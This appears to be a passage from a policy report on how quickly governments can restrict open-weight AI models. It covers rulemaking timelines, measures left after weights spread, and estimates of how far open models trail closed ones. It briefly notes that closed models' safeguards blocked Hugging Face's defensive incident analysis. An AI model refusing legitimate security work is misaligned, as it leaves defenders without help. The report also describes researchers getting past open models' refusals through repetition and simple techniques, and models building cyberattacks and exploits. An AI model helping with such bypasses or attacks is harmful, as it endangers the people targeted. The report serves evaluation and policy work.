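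Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four of these plans, so the decision stage never ended. Procedural requirements were not the obstacle, since neither an executive order nor an Entity List entry needs public comments. One of Axios's sources said that leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. Officials who hear the same request that often, from companies that would profit from it, have reason to discount the next warning even if it is a good one. By July 2026, some of the opponents had left, Kimi K3 had appeared, and the White House was debating restrictions again.

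Statistical research on ordinary rules also suggests that procedure is not the main cause of delay. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, discusses another study by Yackee and Yackee, covering 14,495 federal rules begun between 1988 and 2006. Yackee and Yackee compared rules subject to White House review or one of three other procedural requirements with rules that were not. After they adjusted for differences such as departmental budgets and legal deadlines, they found that the rules with more procedure moved faster. White House review added delay only to a minority of rules that were already stuck for other reasons.

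Yackee and Yackee suspect that agencies give more attention to rules they know the White House will read, so the extra procedure itself probably does not speed up a rule. If they are right, giving a rule more staff and a deadline would help more than cutting steps. The finding is less reassuring for a rule on open weights, which could easily become one of the minority that stall.

### Attempts to speed up the process

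In Yackee and Yackee's data, the median time from proposal to final rule in ordinary rulemaking stayed between 9 and 13 months for two decades after 1987, with no clear trend. The strongest recent push for speed came in October 2025, when OIRA issued a memo on removing regulations. The memo limits OIRA's review to 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face, according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. OIRA also urges agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules they consider unlawful. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) reports that some experts seriously question whether this is legal.

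A new restriction on open weights would not qualify for these shortcuts, because it would add a regulation. It would also be subject to an order from earlier in 2025 that directs agencies to identify ten regulations to eliminate for each significant new one.

The push for speed also did not produce more rules in its first year. OIRA's reviews fell from 554 in 2024 to 449 in 2025. The Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, shrank by about 43%, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats*. New administrations usually start slowly, but agencies have to publish repeals too, so large-scale deregulation should have been visible.

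The other hope is that AI will do the drafting. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), set up under President Trump to cut government, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reports that DOGE promised to cut the staff hours needed by 93%. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury Department tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

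As far as is publicly known, the Department of Transportation went furthest in using AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write rules with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, and told staff that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a first version. He said the rules didn't have to be very good, only "good enough". At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text.

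Gemini has improved since then, and drafting is a large part of the work, so the potential saving is real. But most of the other steps would remain. Suppose an agency meets the 30-day goal, each OIRA review takes 75 days, the comment period lasts 60, AI helps the agency to answer the comments in another 30, and the rule is a major one with a 60-day wait:

30 + 75 + 60 + 30 + 75 + 60 = 330 days.

That is about eleven months, 30 times as long as the eleven days between K3's announcement and the release of its weights. If OIRA also kept to 28 days for each review, the total would fall to 236 days, or nearly eight months. Better software could not bring it much lower, because the agency would then have to skip the proposal or the waiting period, which requires a legal exception.

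Using AI to write rules faster also creates legal risk. Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* relays warnings from former federal officials that judges may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. Agencies must show that their decisions were reasoned, and an agency that cannot explain a passage, or that relied on an invented fact, will struggle to do so. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes that agencies do not disclose which rules they wrote with AI, and readers may be unable to tell, which makes challenges harder (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Opponents can still attack any factual error they find, regardless of whether AI wrote it. A restriction on open weights would have well-funded opponents with strong reasons to look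 for errors, and if a court suspended the rule while it heard the case, developers could publish weights in the meantime.

The Cato Institute objects more broadly that analysis suffers when rules are written quickly, and cites research by the Mercatus Center, a think tank that is also sceptical of regulation. The objection carries some weight here, because an agency that misjudged which models are dangerous could block useful releases and miss harmful ones. But a slow rule can have the same problem, since the models it describes may be out of date when it takes effect.

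The table compares how long the main instruments take. Most of the figures leave out the time spent detecting a problem and making the political decision to act, which may be longer than the rest of the process.

| Instrument | Time to effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US order against a hosted model under existing powers | Hours | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
| Repeal of a recent US rule by Congress | 48 days | Average of 15 repeals, Center for Progressive Reform |
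| US export rule without a prior proposal | Immediate, with four months to comply | AI Diffusion Rule, abandoned before the deadline |
| EU delegated act changing a threshold | 4 to 7 months from published draft | Article 97 of the AI Act and normal feedback period |
| US major rule drafted with AI | About 11 months from start of drafting | Calculation above |
| Ordinary US major rule | About 14 months from proposal | Median of Yackee and Yackee plus the 60-day wait |
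| Ordinary US rule, including drafting | About 4 years to publication | Average of 16 rules, GAO, 2009 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 51 months from proposal to duties, 63 to enforcement | Dates in the Act |
| New US statute and agency | Years | Estimate for the agency alone, Mark and Scher |

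## What a rule can still reach after the weights are public

Most of these instruments would take effect long after a model's weights had spread. A late rule can still restrict what companies and public bodies do with the model, and it may delay or constrain the developer's next release, but it cannot recall copies that have already been distributed.

### Retroactive rules

The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them. This ban covers only criminal penalties, but the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that judges in civil cases should also presume a statute does not apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. The Court had already held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency needs express permission from Congress to make a retroactive rule. A developer who published weights before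 a restriction took effect would therefore have a strong defence against penalties for publishing them.

A government can still regulate what people do with weights that are already public. It can forbid companies to host them, sell access to them or pass them on, and in principle it can forbid anyone to keep them. In December 2018, the US firearms agency gave owners of bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The agency estimated that Americans owned up to 520,000. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2024 because bump stocks did not fit the statute's definition of a machine gun, not because people had bought them legally. A similar rule for weights would be much harder to enforce, since an owner could hand in a disk and keep a copy.

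The EU's AI Act will also apply to older general-purpose models from August 2027. Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model could obey such an order only by deleting its own pages and asking hosts to stop offering the model.

### The export-control exclusion for published files

The US Commerce Department's export controls exclude most unclassified software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen qualify for this exclusion automatically. The department could use export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because Anthropic still held the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work after publication,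 but only at the right chokepoints.

The department has narrowed this exclusion before. Since March 2020, its controls have covered files posted online that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. It could add a similar exception for weights without asking for comments first. The exception could stop an American developer from publishing weights and stop Hugging Face, an American company, from sending K3's files abroad. But Moonshot could still post them on ModelScope in China. An American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it, and export controls do not cover imports.

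Opponents would probably also challenge the exception as a restriction on free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way.

### Three attempts to withdraw published files

The gun-file exception arose from a failed attempt to remove files from the internet. In early May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted the files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. Forbes reported that people had downloaded the files over 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May, the State Department told the group to take them down, citing weapons export rules. The group complied, but copies stayed available on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

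The State Department's letter came within days of the Liberator's release and failed to recover the files, but it was far more effective against later releases, restraining the publisher for five years. The publisher, Defense Distributed, sued in 2015 and kept its files offline until a 2018 settlement allowed it to post them again. It did so that July, and a federal judge blocked the files within days at the request of several states. The Commerce Department's exception took effect almost seven years after the first release.

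Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2 was nearly as fast as a recall can be, because the developer itself wanted the model back and needed no legal procedure. Its researchers published the language model on 15 April 2024 and removed it about a day later, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, as the licence allowed. Commercial hosts went on offering the largest version.

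National measures against DeepSeek in early 2025 mostly targeted its app. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 January, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices on 4 February. In mid-February, at the urging of South Korea's privacy regulator, DeepSeek withdrew the app from the country's app stores until late April. People who had already installed it could keep using it.

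None of these measures removed the weights from circulation. According to Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, within a week of R1's release users had published over 500 derivatives, with a total of 2.5 million downloads. Microsoft was offering the model on its own cloud before Italy acted. The measures still achieved part of their purpose, because the regulators were mainly worried about personal data on Chinese servers, and someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek.

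### Who remains within reach

The people and companies around a model are easier to regulate than its files. The table compares the main targets, with times counted from a political decision to act and assuming the government already has the legal power it needs. Nobody knows exactly what share of use each target accounts for, because running a model on a private machine leaves no public record.

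| Target | Time to act | Use within reach | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Hours to days | New downloads from the sites that comply | Existing copies, torrents, foreign repositories |
| Cloud hosts | Days to weeks | Most use of very large models, little use of small ones | Foreign hosts, companies with their own servers |
| Companies with the model in their products | Almost at once to six months per use | Most open commercial use in the country | Unlabelled derivatives, private users, foreign companies |
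| Public procurement | Days for government devices, longer for contracts | Government use, and contractors if the rule includes them | Nearly all private use |
| Sanctions on the developer | Immediately | The developer's own services and its purchases | Most use of weights already published |
| The developer's next version | Days to months | Future releases only | Every model already published |

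A government can act fastest against repositories, but removing a whole family of models from them is hard. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A repository can delete those that name Qwen as their parent, but it will miss some of the others. Removal could still prevent many downloads, since most come after the first week, although some people would go to another site.

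Hosts are a better target for a model as large as K3, because few users can run it themselves. After K3's launch, the White House again considered its shelved order on host liability. If Baseten and Fireworks stopped offering K3, their customers would need a foreign host or expensive servers of their own. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a company can run the weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators would struggle to see which model it uses. A company could also host a model through a foreign subsidiary, although cloud providers' identity checks and US export law, which can apply abroad, would make this harder.

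Officials may not need a ban, because companies that sell to the public care about their reputation and their government contracts. Government sources told Axios, according to Tom's Hardware, that the plan in July 2026 was to use procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure to get US companies to drop Chinese models. This can work only on companies that know and admit which models they are using. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

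Procurement rules are easier to adopt because a government is deciding what it will buy. Australia banned DeepSeek from official devices 15 days after R1's release. Such a rule directly covers only a small part of the economy, but it can reach further if it applies to everything a contractor does for the government. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) describes procurement bans as one of the main US responses by October 2026, alongside technical defences and support for American open models.

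Sanctions on a developer have proved weaker than they sound. The Entity List restricts exports to a company, but not the use of files the company has already released. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept publishing weights. The US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs GLM-5.2 in production. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that, by September 2026, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

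Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to deal with a developer at all. But the statute that authorizes most of these sanctions exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unsettled whether the exemption would protect downloads of weights.

Getting officials to agree has again taken longer than the procedure. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that a panel of government departments had approved the listings by June 2026, but that the administration delayed them to avoid friction with Beijing. After K3's launch in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought some listings seemed certain. Zhou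 found in mid-October that the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another developer's model), which is the main complaint.

### The developer's next version

The United States cannot forbid a company in Beijing to publish a model, but it can make the company's next model slower or more expensive to train. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, three days after the department filed it. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a delay of 90 days, to mid-February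 2027. Even that would be far sooner than an ordinary major rule could take effect.

The rule may already be affecting release plans. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip from November into 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to 12 or more. The companies may find other chips, but if these forecasts are right, the rule could delay K3's successor by about half a year, even though it does nothing about K3 itself.

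Measures against distillation may delay Chinese developers less if distillation does not explain K3's performance. Uren cites two people who doubt that it does, Dean Ball of OpenAI and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Ball's view is notable because OpenAI would benefit if the public blamed distillation.

Only the Chinese government can directly stop a Chinese developer from publishing. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Uren mentions reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. Such restrictions would probably limit future releases more than any US measure would, but K3's weights would remain public.

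### How adoption makes delay expensive

A late rule also has to displace models that companies already rely on. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, published a joint report on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading repository, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

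The two chairmen, both Republicans, compare this with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen warn that removing entrenched Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

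The companies' evidence points to a shorter time. The chairmen themselves write that replacing derivatives "can take months of work". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash told the chairmen it had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Software is easier to replace than radios on thousands of towers, and "years" seems too long for a company that knows which models it is running.

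Finding the models could take longer than replacing them. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so their payment records would not show where the models came from, and a derivative model may pass through several products under new names. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Such a list would be useful well before any ban because it would show the government whom the ban would affect and companies what they would have to replace.

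Price is another obstacle to a ban. According to Tom's Hardware, a million output tokens cost $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 with Claude Fable 5. Coinbase's chief executive says Chinese models have helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. Companies that would lose these savings have a reason to oppose a ban, and their number grows while officials deliberate. By the time Lawfare published an article on the aftermath of K3's release, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

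Compliance also lengthens the response. An ordinary major rule takes effect about 14 months after it is proposed. If DoorDash waited until then to start replacing its embedded model, it would finish about 20 months after the proposal. By comparison, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro just over three months after those of K3.

### Whether late measures are worth having

Critics argue that late restrictions mostly burden people who obey them. Export controls may gain time, according to an article in Just Security, but are unlikely to succeed once open weights have spread innovation around the world. Uren opposes an outright US ban because defenders use these models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on cybersecurity broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran GLM-5.2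 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. A ban would stop a company in that position from using the model, but an attacker could keep using the same weights.

The case for acting late rests on the hardware that large models need. If US hosts stop serving K3, most customers will choose another model instead of buying servers, so a measure aimed at perhaps a few dozen companies can change what thousands of others do. The measure would also make large-scale misuse harder, because a group running thousands of automated attacks at once would have to rent many powerful servers, and each rental creates a customer record that investigators can follow.

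These two views are partly about different users. Measures taken after release can reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, because those companies are visible and have something to lose. They do little against a small, well-funded group that already has the files. The House chairmen cite public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. South Korea's measures against DeepSeek's app the year before could not have prevented those break-ins.

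Measures against hosts also become less effective as smaller models with performance like K3's let people use home computers instead of a host. A government that relies on hosts to slow the spread therefore still has to act within weeks or a few months.

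## How far open models trail closed ones, and the warning this gives

Governments have more options before a model's weights are public than afterwards. They get some warning because closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, a lead time that NTIA calls the "policymaking runway". Most estimates published in 2026 put the lead between three and eight months.

### How researchers measure lead time

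Researchers match an open-weight model to the earliest closed model that did at least as well on the same tests, then subtract the release dates. A simple version of the formula comes from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*:

lead time = D − T,

where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had an equal or higher score.

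For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that score on 5 March 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so the lead time was 3.4 months. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The formula measures how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's level, but not how long an open-weight model will take to reach 60.

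### The AI Security Institute's cyber study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen were for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

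The second part simulated attacks on whole networks. The simulation that AISI describes in most detail targets a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
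|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Network attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one network attack | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 |
| Cost of one short task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

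AISI concludes that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best at hacking. AISI chose the 70 tasks from a set of 96 so it could compare the results with older ones. But the 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check how much the gap has narrowed.

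AISI has less confidence in the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model may stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task, and the step count does not show which. The simulated networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results do not show that any of these models could break into a well-protected company.

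The study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

The costs are based on each developer's advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, one network attack with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is less skilled, but an attacker can afford to let it fail many times. AISI got past V4-Pro's few refusals by repeating the request.

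### Why the estimates differ

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) borrows a method from the marking of school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

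CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that were not all given the same tests. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it and is one of the models AISI matched it to on the short tasks.

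Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues tested models on "agentic" work, meaning long tasks, such as programming and web research, that a model does largely by itself. The table lists these estimates beside Epoch AI's later figures for hacking, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

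| Source | Published in 2026 | What it tested | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4-Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight models from January to May, overall | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2, overall | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
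| Cloutier and colleagues | August | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, agentic work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would put it about two months behind. But on a private programming test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

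Prompts can also change scores. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. A criminal group may put more effort than a government tester into getting results from one model, so a quick test could overestimate the lead time that matters for security.

Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations, meaning the closed model was not clearly better. The average lag under this rule was four months. It rose to six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

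Epoch AI's October figure for hacking also counts from a different date. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the level of the best closed models six to seven months before October. But Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only four or five months after those models. Barry's estimate therefore does not show that the gap has widened since AISI's study.

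Epoch AI's overall average has a similar bias. It measures the gap every day, and between open-weight releases the gap grows by a day each day. That average gives the gap on a typical day, which is useful to a company choosing a model, but a regulator needs to know the gap on the day of an open-weight release, when it is smallest.

The starting date matters just as much, because a closed model exists before customers can use it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5. Anthropic announced an early version, Mythos Preview, in April. If GLM-5.3 counts as the open-weight match, the lead time was about six months from the end of training, four from the announcement and two from the release of Fable 5. Officials get the six-month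 warning only if the developer tells them about its internal tests. These comparisons also leave out models that leading laboratories never release, so the true technical gap may be longer than the measured one.

Even the longest of these estimates, 8 to 10 months, is shorter than the 11 months an agency would need for a major US rule drafted with AI. A four-month lead could end while officials were still deliberating.

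### Jumps, copying and uneven progress

An average can also hide large changes from one release to the next. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend for closed models. AISI cautions that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat these jumps.

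If open-weight models had stayed six months behind the old trend, one would have matched Mythos Preview around May 2027. GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026, scoring 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index against 165 for Mythos Preview. Closed models were gaining about two points a month in 2026, so the five-point gap is about two and a half months of progress. Some scores on the index rest on only a few tests, but Mythos Preview's jump above the old trend clearly did not give governments an extra seven months.

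Cloutier and colleagues see a recurring cycle in which one closed laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how to copy it. By their measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first "reasoning" model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. They took 4.8 or 6 months to match the first agentic model, depending on which closed model is counted as first. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time to catch up halves with each new type of model, but they base this on only three types. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, report that CAISI found the overall gap widening as recently as May. CAISI's finding predates GLM-5.2, and the narrowing gap AISI reported concerns only hacking, so the long-term direction remains unclear.

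Distillation can shorten the gap because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power and fewer discoveries of its own. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. Anthropic gave no measurement, and it would benefit commercially from action against copying.

An April 2026 White House memorandum claimed that copied models look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but fall short of it. If so, those benchmarks understate the lead time of closed models. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that the memorandum's claim was true until a few months earlier but no longer always holds, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

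Distilling a model requires access to its answers, so a closed developer may extend its lead by limiting who can use a new model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Z.ai still nearly matched it in four months, but GPT-5.5, which was almost as good at hacking, had been available to customers since April. This case therefore doesn't show how much time a restricted release can gain.

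Open-weight models also catch up faster in some skills than in others. Only about seven weeks after Fable 5's release, K3 outscored it on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, although they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 was significantly below the newest closed models in hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

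Progress can be uneven even within hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench. Z.ai and CAISI may have used different settings, but the scores suggest that GLM-5.3 was about two months behind at finding vulnerabilities and at least four months behind at exploiting them.

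Independent tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 can carry out complex attacks, but not reliably. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

An open-weight release also makes a capability available without the closed model's protections. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had also never refused to help build attacks. Many criminals may only be able to use a capability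 once an open-weight model has it, even if a closed model had it months earlier.

### Using the lead time to prepare

The lead time also helps people who have no power to regulate. Researchers can use the closed model to learn which harms are realistic, and defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before attackers have a model as capable. Anthropic organised its early release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, for this purpose. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

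Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She argued that capabilities will eventually spread, and that governments should use the time to strengthen society's defences rather than rely on preventing that spread. This approach can work without other countries agreeing to a restriction, but it requires closed developers to give defenders early access and defenders to move quickly.

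Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for the Firefox browser before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the original flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page was enough for an attack to steal a user's files and passwords. Software makers will therefore need to deliver updates faster as well as find more flaws, because attackers can use a published fix to attack users who don't yet have the update.

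Many organisations cannot install updates quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face is more optimistic, because a defence that stops one attack can be reused against millions of others. Both can be right, since a shared defence protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

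Governments have not always used this lead time well. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after the warning.

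Biology is the hardest case for the adaptation-buffer argument. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but that defending against it would take years even in the best case. Its example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The US authorised the first of those vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but 11 months is still longer than any lead time in the estimates above. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses took longer still.

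It is less certain how much current models would help such an attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. But if models become dangerous in this way, four to seven months will not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Work on defences against many diseases, such as better ventilation and stocks of protective masks, can begin before any model has the capability, because it does not depend on knowing which virus an attacker will choose.

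## Where to set a trigger when the response is slow

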